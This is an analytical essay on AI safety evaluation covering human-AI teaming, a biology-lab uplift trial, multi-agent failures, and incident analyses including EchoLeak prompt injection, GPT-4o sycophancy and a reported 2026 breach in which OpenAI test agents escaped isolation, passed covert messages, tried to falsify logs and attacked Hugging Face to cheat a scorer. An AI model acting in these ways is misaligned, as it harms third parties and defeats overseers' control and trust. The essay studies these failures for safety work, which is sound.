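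*g* = (average result together − average result of the comparison group) / (standard deviation of the results).

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This average conceals large differences. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the design, the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy all stayed the same while the task changed:

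| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's score alone was not enough to predict that people would make the results worse in one task and much better in the other. Both combinations had room to improve. If the people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be correct on about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). With the birds, people almost always chose the correct answer when either they or the AI had it, but with the reviews they did worse than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers.

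Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The pooled results fit this explanation, since combining people with AI improved performance when people were better alone (*g* = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

A better model would probably raise the combined score, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the loss, because it would also outperform people at more tasks, and human involvement has tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI is better. Testing the model alone can't reveal the loss, which depends on which answers people reject. Although the loss comes from interaction, testing the model and the people separately would often have correctly predicted whether the two together would do better or worse than the better one alone.

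Most of these experiments asked people to choose among fixed options, and people made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations. The results may not apply to writing or design, where the few available experiments suggested a gain. A hospital may also have reasons other than accuracy to keep a doctor in charge.

Later work with language models has found some of the same difficulties. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-related questions with a model's help, without being warned that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help raised their accuracy but also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. This gives some support to the worry that a nurse would check a better model less carefully, though it doesn't show that physicians become less careful as a model improves.

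One proposed remedy is to show users how uncertain the model is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested this with difficult medical questions. People answered 65.7% of the questions correctly without the information and 61.7% to 64.8% with it, depending on which of three ways it was presented. The differences were not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from telling people how confident the AI was. The uncertainty estimates may be part of the problem, because language models are often overconfident. A tester can measure this without users by checking whether answers the model rates as 90% certain are right about 90% of the time.

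### Novices in a laboratory

Misuse is less worrying when a model's users lack the skills to apply its knowledge. Language models score well on written biology tests, including ones about viruses, but making a virus also takes practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped novices with this kind of laboratory work.

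Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both had the same tasks, equipment and internet access, and up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that together modelled producing a virus. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

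Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could plausibly have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

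Other measures suggest a modest benefit. For growing cells, one of the core tasks, the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) again included no effect.

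The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August. The trial's results are evidence about the models available then, not about current ones, which may be more useful to a novice.

The study also doesn't establish that interaction caused the gap between written tests and laboratory results. A model can't handle a pipette, so there was no model-only score on the laboratory tasks for comparison. Some of the trouble came from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Testing the model alone could have found those errors, and a better model could avoid them. Other difficulties involved the user. Many benchmark questions come from experts who use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a bad answer. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture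 to one, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better advice might not help someone who needs to see how to make a careful hand movement.

### Teams of agents

An agent's "user" can be another agent. Developers often give several agents different roles, such as programmer and reviewer, in the hope that they will correct each other. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley studied why such systems fail. Expert annotators read records of popular multi-agent systems attempting more than 150 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups:

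| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 42% | An agent ignores its role or doesn't know when to stop |
| Coordination | about 37% | An agent withholds information that another needs |
| Checking | about 21% | A reviewer confirms that a program runs, but not that it does its job |

The shares count the kinds of failure that annotators saw, not their causes. An agent that ignores its role has failed to follow an instruction, and a tester could look for that with a single model. The tester could even check for withheld information this way, by giving the model a fact that an imaginary colleague needs and seeing whether it passes the fact on.

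Cemri and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of design when they changed ChatDev, a set of agents that imitates a software company. They kept the model, GPT-4o, and the programming tasks the same. ChatDev originally succeeded on 25% of the tasks. Clearer instructions about each agent's role raised this to 34.4%, and a new arrangement that sent work back for further review raised it to 40.6%. Testing GPT-4o alone couldn't have predicted these differences, because the result would be the same for every design. However, the gains are uncertain, since the percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32. Most tasks still failed under the best design, and a stronger model might have helped more than either change.

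*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same classification to agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, agents criticised one another's estimates until the minority with the correct view gave it up. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reached a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. A tester could reproduce the second failure by giving a single agent an empty report. The first failure depends more on the interaction, because the pressure on the minority comes from what the other agents write.

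Some failures that look like poor teamwork have a simpler cause. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model must first list a set number of agents in an exact format. With a fairly small model, Qwen 2.5 14B, formatting errors caused 53% of the failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. In those cases the system produced no final answer, although the agents might have been able to do the task. Asking the model for such a list a few hundred times would have revealed the problem. A more capable model could fix it, and so might software that accepts small variations in the format.

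### Groups that follow the majority

Agents with the same job can also influence one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. The agents chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, a randomly selected agent received the opinions of all the others and then chose its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

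When a group began evenly divided, it usually settled on the opinion towards which the model leaned. If most agents began with the opposite opinion, the group often stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues described an agent's choice with the formula

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))].

Here *P* is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and *m* is the share of agents who support that opinion minus the share who support the other. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures the agent's own leaning. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

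Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the agent chooses its preferred opinion 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support the other opinion, *m* is −0.8 and the agent chooses its preferred one only 6% of the time. A group can remain stuck against its own leaning if *β* is greater than 1 and

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh reverses tanh. For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a leaning of 0.1 is too weak to free the group, while a leaning of 0.4 would be enough.

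More than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs fell below the limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 Mini. An attacker could exploit this by adding agents whose opinions never change. On one question about gender, 35 such agents shifted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they left, but on renewable energy even 225 had no lasting effect.

The method De Marzo and colleagues used suggests that testing a single model can reveal this type of group failure, although they call such failures invisible to component-level evaluation and conclude that testing agents individually can't guarantee that a group will be safe. Every point on the curve comes from asking one model one question, with a list of other agents' opinions in the message, and a tester could invent that list. Once the researchers had measured the curve, their formula correctly separated the groups that would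 stay stuck from those that would recover. A developer who tested the model without mentioning other agents would miss the problem, but she could fix the test by adding such a list, without running a group.

More capable models might make things worse, since De Marzo and colleagues found that they tended to follow the majority more closely. It is less clear how much this matters for safety. "Misaligned" in their experiments means contrary to the model's usual leaning, and some of the pairs, such as cats and dogs, had little to do with safety. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, without arguments or evidence, so following the majority was not unreasonable.

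Conformity can also help. *Physics of Agents* (2026), a study of more than 10,000 simulated groups, reports that the same mechanisms improved factual decisions in some settings and amplified political bias in others. A statistical model of how agents update their opinions could also predict the groups' behaviour. However, the groups answered one yes-or-no question at a time, which makes them much easier to predict than agents doing open-ended work.

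### Delegation and shared resources

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) argues that a chain of command can produce harm even when every agent in it is aligned. Its experiments compare an agent that receives a harmful request directly with one that may pass the request to a subordinate, which in some cases has tools. But a single model makes the decision to delegate, so a tester could study that decision by offering the model an imaginary subordinate and reading the order it writes. She could then give the order to a second model to see whether it obeys. She would need to connect the two models only if they negotiated or if the results of one step changed the next.

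Competition for a shared resource is a better candidate for a group-level failure, because whether one agent's request does harm depends on how many others make one at the same time. In one experiment in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents shared a resource that could serve two at a time. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to use it, three or more would have overloaded it 31.25% of the time. Groups of smaller models overloaded it 53.8% of the time, and groups of larger models 72.5%.

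The researchers suggest that better reasoning may make the agents' choices more alike, but that can't fully explain the overloads. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least 2.2 requests each time (0.725 × 3), more than the coin-tossers' average of two. The larger models must also have made requests too often, which a tester could have noticed by watching one of them. The researchers warn that the large and small models may have been told to adopt different personalities, so model size may not have caused the difference.

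*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that, in a group of copies of one model, agents that respond to the situation can behave exactly like agents that follow a fixed habit. If every copy contributes half its money to a common fund, for example, an observer can't tell whether each one is reacting to the risk or would always contribute half. To find out, experimenters have to vary the stakes and the other agents' behaviour while keeping the model the same. If an agent does the same thing every time, they can predict the group's behaviour from that agent's alone.

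Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can itself make a group's results worse. Putting one agent in charge is a possible solution, but not when the group formed without anyone designing it. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent that serves its own user better may be harder for the others to work with. A tester could test one agent on invented conflicts, but she would have to know what the other users wanted and how their agents would reply.

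Working in a group doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards, even if its developers train it for the group's success. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of whether agents rewarded in training for collective results would join in harmful group actions. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report, at every stage of training tested. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a model well behind the leading ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises organisations that deploy agents to test them together even after each has passed on its own, and to include in those tests separate deployments that share a model or a tool.

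## Which approach would have anticipated the failures that have happened?

An experimenter can test whether an interaction causes a failure by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the failure goes away, but nobody can do this with a past accident. Hindsight also makes both approaches look better than they were. After a crash, a systems-based analyst can nearly always name a constraint that nobody enforced, and a component-based analyst can describe the one test that would have caught the fault.

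### A rule against hindsight

An approach should get credit only for a warning that people drew from it before the failure, or would have drawn if they had followed its handbook using what they knew at the time. It should get no credit for a test that people designed after reading the accident report, or for a monitor that they improved with the accident in mind.

The rule is easier to apply to STPA, which has a handbook with fixed steps, than to component testing, which has no single procedure. The nearest equivalent to the handbook is what competent testers were already doing, such as measuring error rates, varying the inputs and working out the effects of each part's failure.

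STPA also has an unfair advantage because it is so broad. An analyst who lists 128 scenarios for a medical practice will often include the one that later happens, but one warning among 128 may not change what anyone does. A warning deserves more credit if it points to a decision that someone could have made differently.

Famous failures make component tests look worse than they are. When testers find a flaw in a model and the developers fix it before release, nobody writes a case report. Public failures are those that got past the checks in use, and most checks on AI have examined the model. Case reports can therefore show what an approach missed, but not how often it works.

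### Sorting the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the recipient's private data.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | In EchoLeak |
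|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and feedback, learning method, standing instructions, software around the model | The software didn't filter out the hidden instructions |
| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the available information | The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
| Cognitive error | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway |

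Public information doesn't settle which of the two cognitive errors occurred. To find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and any reasoning the model wrote down. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe visible mistakes, without assuming the agent has a human-like mind.

Their "system factors" include the training data and the learning method, so a component-based analyst would study many of them too. The scheme also has no separate category for organisational causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use, has one level for organisational influences and another for unsafe supervision. Some AI failures are hard to explain without such causes, so the scheme needs a fourth category for them.

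### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software didn't register that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

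The car had enough time to stop when it first detected her. At 40 miles an hour it would travel about 18 metres a second. With hard braking on a dry road, at roughly 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance would be

*v*²/2*a* = 18²/14 ≈ 23 metres.

It would cover about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 22 metres in 1.2 seconds, and even full braking might not quite have stopped it in that distance.

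The car didn't brake fully anyway. Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and Volvo's own automatic brakes were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she was watching a video on her phone, and the software alerted her only about a fifth of a second before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and they listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

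A component-based analyst could have found the software fault without hindsight. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that pedestrians had crossed at that part of the road before. Testers could have put a dummy with a bicycle in front of the car on a closed track. An engineer using failure mode and effects analysis would have listed "wrong classification" and asked what it led to. After studying the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's claim is evidence that the fault was fixable, but not that its tests would have found the fault.

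Leveson and Thomas's handbook appeared only in 2018, but Leveson had already described STPA in her 2012 book. An analyst following it would have listed "the operator doesn't brake when the software fails to" and looked for reasons this might happen. One reason is that people get bored watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed the operator's inattention. The analyst would also have seen that only the operator could stop the car quickly, because Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking, and that the software gave the operator no useful warning.

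Both approaches would therefore have produced a warning, but the systems-based one would have covered more of what went wrong. The Uber team that ran the Arizona tests didn't properly try either, because it had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

### A score that predicted cost

The American program that chose patients for extra care is a harder case for component testing. It underestimated how ill Black patients were. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with patients' actual health. They estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of extra-care patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

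The model had learned to predict cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a tester worried about racial bias could have checked each group separately and found nothing wrong. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the cause is a system factor, the choice of training data, and there is no cognitive error.

An analyst using STPA would begin with a loss, such as a seriously ill patient getting no extra help. The corresponding hazard is a low score for a patient with great needs. To find causes, the analyst would ask what the score measured and learn that it measured past spending. Researchers had known for decades that Black Americans often received less care for the same illness, and hospitals already had the health records needed to check whether this distorted the scores.

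This is an advantage of the systems-based approach, but it depends on how the analyst words the loss. Health insurers and hospitals run such programmes partly to save money. If the loss is "avoidable spending on patients we could have helped earlier", a score that predicts spending looks sensible. A component test can also check whether the scores match patients' health, once somebody raises that question.

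### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the incident, on 29 April and 2 May.

According to the second account, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable results, released the update, and later called that decision wrong.

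The causes are mostly system factors. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's suspicion that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but together tipped the model towards sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have been enough. A test of the finished model could have caught the problem if it measured sycophancy.

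OpenAI could have designed such a test beforehand, because researchers had warned in 2023 that users may reward answers for being agreeable rather than correct, and had published ways to measure the problem. Component testing deserves some credit for this case, but the checks that OpenAI ran do not.

The trial with users is a harder case for the systems-based approach. It examined people and the model together, as Weidinger and colleagues recommend, but its result was wrong because it measured whether people liked the model. An analyst using STPA would have treated users' approval as feedback and asked how it could mislead OpenAI. She might well have noticed that people enjoy flattery. Similarly, a practice manager who sees only how fast a nurse approves prescriptions might mistake carelessness for efficiency.

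She would also have asked who could stop the release. The expert testers gave the only clear warning beforehand, based on their own judgement from using the model. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would block future releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI explained the causes in a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate investigation.

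The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the model was trained to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents.

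OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the computers around them when their proper tools were missing or broken, and they got the reward if this helped them finish the task. Agents that were supposed to work separately also learned to leave each other messages. The overall rate stayed fairly steady, but more serious messages, such as those sharing data, became much more common.

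The choice of tasks made this worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its public products. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning covered many training runs but not this test. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could all reach the same internal service, which they used to communicate and eventually to get out.

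Messages from other agents also overcame some agents' reluctance. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it a six-minute deadline. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, treating another agent's message as permission was a cognitive error. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part.

The organisational causes go back to late May, when an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team removed the access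 it knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

These dates come mainly from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. She adds that OpenAI didn't publish the agents' instructions, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents exceeded them.

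OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But these factors were connected. Impossible tasks keep persistent agents working, and stuck agents have more reason to ask other agents for help. There was also reason to expect each of them, since OpenAI had trained its models for persistence and teamwork, and ExploitGym's developers had suspected that some of its tasks were impossible.

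### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This doesn't count under the rule against hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. A stronger candidate is auto-review, a tool in OpenAI's coding product in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. OpenAI tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. If the version it tested was the one in use in July, OpenAI already had a safeguard that could have helped.

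An ordinary component test, run without a second model, might also have given a warning. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems exploit flaws in how people score them. A tester could have given the model a task with no solution and a broken tool, then recorded whether it stopped, asked for help or started probing the computer. The tester could also have added a fake message from another agent to see whether the model would obey it.

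An analyst using STPA would have looked at the people who could stop the evaluation. One unsafe control action is "staff let the evaluation continue after agents have reached the internet". Possible causes include an alert that nobody understands and information that stays with one team. Mylius gave a real advance warning in 2025 with a scenario in which staff at a hypothetical company delay shutting down an agent that is sending data out. In his scenario, urgency and a lack of authority held staff back, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff judged that stopping was unnecessary.

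OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone using STPA in June could have proposed that rule without knowing anything about the agents' methods.

She would have had more trouble saying how urgent it was. Whether continuing the test was reckless depended on what these agents were likely to do next, and the on-call staff needed evidence about the model to judge that. If they had known that serious forms of unauthorised communication were rising during training, they would have found the June alert much more alarming.

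One of the outside investigators wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is a reason to doubt that either approach would have predicted an attack on this scale. But OpenAI didn't need to predict the attack to stop the test in June.

### Three explanations of the same incident

Commentators have called the incident a normal accident, a systems problem and an alignment problem (a failure to get a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). They disagree mainly about what to fix first.

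The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) adopts Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable. But it argues that society can decide that tolerating occasional accidents is better than redesigning a complex system, and can use those accidents to prepare for deliberate attacks. Its precedent is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the early internet and led to the first national computer emergency response team.

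Perrow's theory, in which trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it, fits only part of the incident. Much of the break-in happened within 13 hours. But 46 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and the break-in on 11 July, and staff noticed the problem more than once during that time. The essay came out nine days before OpenAI's full report, so it could cover little of this. Calling the accident inevitable also makes it too easy to overlook the decision to continue.

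In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar blames poor basic engineering. He argues that OpenAI gave the model permissive instructions and tools, failed to watch its network traffic closely enough, and let agents alter the records of their own actions. The last point is weaker than it looks, because although agents did try to falsify their records, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders used.

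The best evidence for Haldar's view is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the model's tendency to attack computers outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. This large effect came from changing the system rather than the weights, but it might still not be enough for a test with thousands of runs. If the model had attacked such computers in one run in ten before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in ten of every 10,000 runs. Even a few attacks could matter, because in this incident a single agent could start the message board that hundreds of others later used.

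Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The agents' aims support this. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. The agents behaved worse because they were trying to beat a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises one.

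The agents' effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer. Better isolation might have stopped them, but it wouldn't have removed their tendency to cheat, and they could have cheated in another setting. However, they learned that tendency partly from faulty training tasks that OpenAI's staff had built and failed to repair, so even the alignment explanation includes an organisational cause.

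Unlike the Mars Polar Lander's parts, OpenAI's did not all meet their specifications. The software had security flaws, the model broke the limits on its task, and staff misjudged an alert. The incident is therefore weak evidence that systems can cause harm when no part has failed. It is better evidence that several people can each know part of a warning without anyone acting on all of it.

### Who knew what

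The four cases differ in what people could have found out and in what they already knew.

| Case | What component tests could have shown | What systems-based analysis could have shown | What was known | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software loses track of a person when it reclassifies her | One bored operator is the last safeguard | Emergency braking was erratic, so it was off | Uber's developers |
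| Extra care | Scores understate illness, if testers compare them with health | Spending is poor evidence of need | Black patients often received less care for the same illness | Health researchers; the developers knew that they were predicting cost |
| GPT-4o | The model flatters users, if a test measures it | Approval rewards flattery, and testers can't stop a release | The model's behaviour felt slightly off | Expert testers and those who approved the release |
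| Hugging Face | The model probes its surroundings when it is stuck | Staff may continue a test after an alert | Agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages | An internal team in May; on-call staff in June |

Component tests could have revealed an important fault in every case, but in two cases only if the testers had thought to compare scores with health or to measure flattery. A list of possible harms would have helped them think of these checks. In Tempe and at OpenAI, people inside the company also had reason for concern before the failure. A clear rule about who had to act on a bad result would have helped them more than further testing.

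### Can anyone count the causes?

We can't tell from four well-documented cases whether most AI failures start in the model or in its surroundings, and there is no sound count of causes from a large database of incidents either.

The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes all three as voluntary and crowdsourced, and says such databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, so they usually can't see a company's internal records.

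Without those records, classifiers have to guess at causes. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database lists the cause as "distributional bias", a problem with the training data, but better information might have shown that the company had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Ezell and colleagues also cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A simple scheme could still record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

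Reporting bias could reverse the result of a count. Suppose that a database contains 80 incidents caused by models and 20 caused by the organisations around them. If outsiders report 40% of the first kind but only 5% of the second, the true totals are

80 / 0.4 = 200 and 20 / 0.05 = 400.

Two-thirds of the incidents would then be organisational, although the database attributes four-fifths to models. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that a database would overstate the share of incidents caused by models, because anyone can post a screenshot of a strange answer, while a decision to ignore an alert usually stays inside the company. The June alert at OpenAI became public only because a break-in led to an investigation.

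Analysts can correct for this when they know how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

METR has started a more detailed collection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR looked for misbehaving agents, so its list can't be used to estimate how often models are to blame for AI failures in general. It wants outside experts to investigate the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data.

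Even with full access, a count would depend on how investigators treat incidents with several causes. If they record only one cause for the Hugging Face incident, they have to choose among the training, the impossible tasks, the missing safeguards and the decision in June. If they record all of them, the totals measure how often each kind of cause contributes, but not how much difference removing it would have made.

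Mandatory reports could eventually provide better data. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a draft of its code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market. They may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI never released it.

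## Should safety be required of the model, the system or its use?

Anyone who writes a law or company policy on AI has to decide, as the drafters of the EU's reporting duty did, when a duty begins and who bears it. The duty could fall on the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product around it, or the organisation that uses the product. The choice depends partly on whether a model can be safe or unsafe before anyone uses it.

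### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety cannot be answered by considering the model alone. Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In their own small tests, language models could write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of these emails is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to.

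If a criminal and a marketing manager send the same request *x*, the model receives the same input from both, so

P(refuse, given *x* from the criminal) = P(refuse, given *x* from the manager).

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 such requests come from criminals. A model that refuses nine requests in ten would stop nine phishing emails and 8,991 harmless ones. Further training could make it refuse more or fewer requests, but it couldn't help the model tell criminals from other senders.

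Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about biological weapons and disinformation. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary biology, and the hard part is the practical work, which few novices in the laboratory trial completed even with a model's help. A propagandist could use a truthful model by asking for accurate summaries of real news stories and adding the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

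In "AI Safety Is Not a Model Property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want experts to test models by attacking them, but mainly to learn what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool from its own model might discover a danger it couldn't fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

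The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are writing mainly about misuse and that their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents, reward hacking and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is wrong legal or medical advice. Even for misuse, they make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they say models should refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented.

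One can accept the phishing example and still hold that safety is sometimes a property of the model. On this view, some safeguards work best in the model, while others belong in the software around it or in the rules for its use, so developers have to choose among them for each harm rather than rule out either kind. This differs little in principle from Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they say that aligning models isn't useless. A safeguard in the model suits harms that are visible in the request or the answer, and it protects people in every product that uses the model, at least until someone retrains it.

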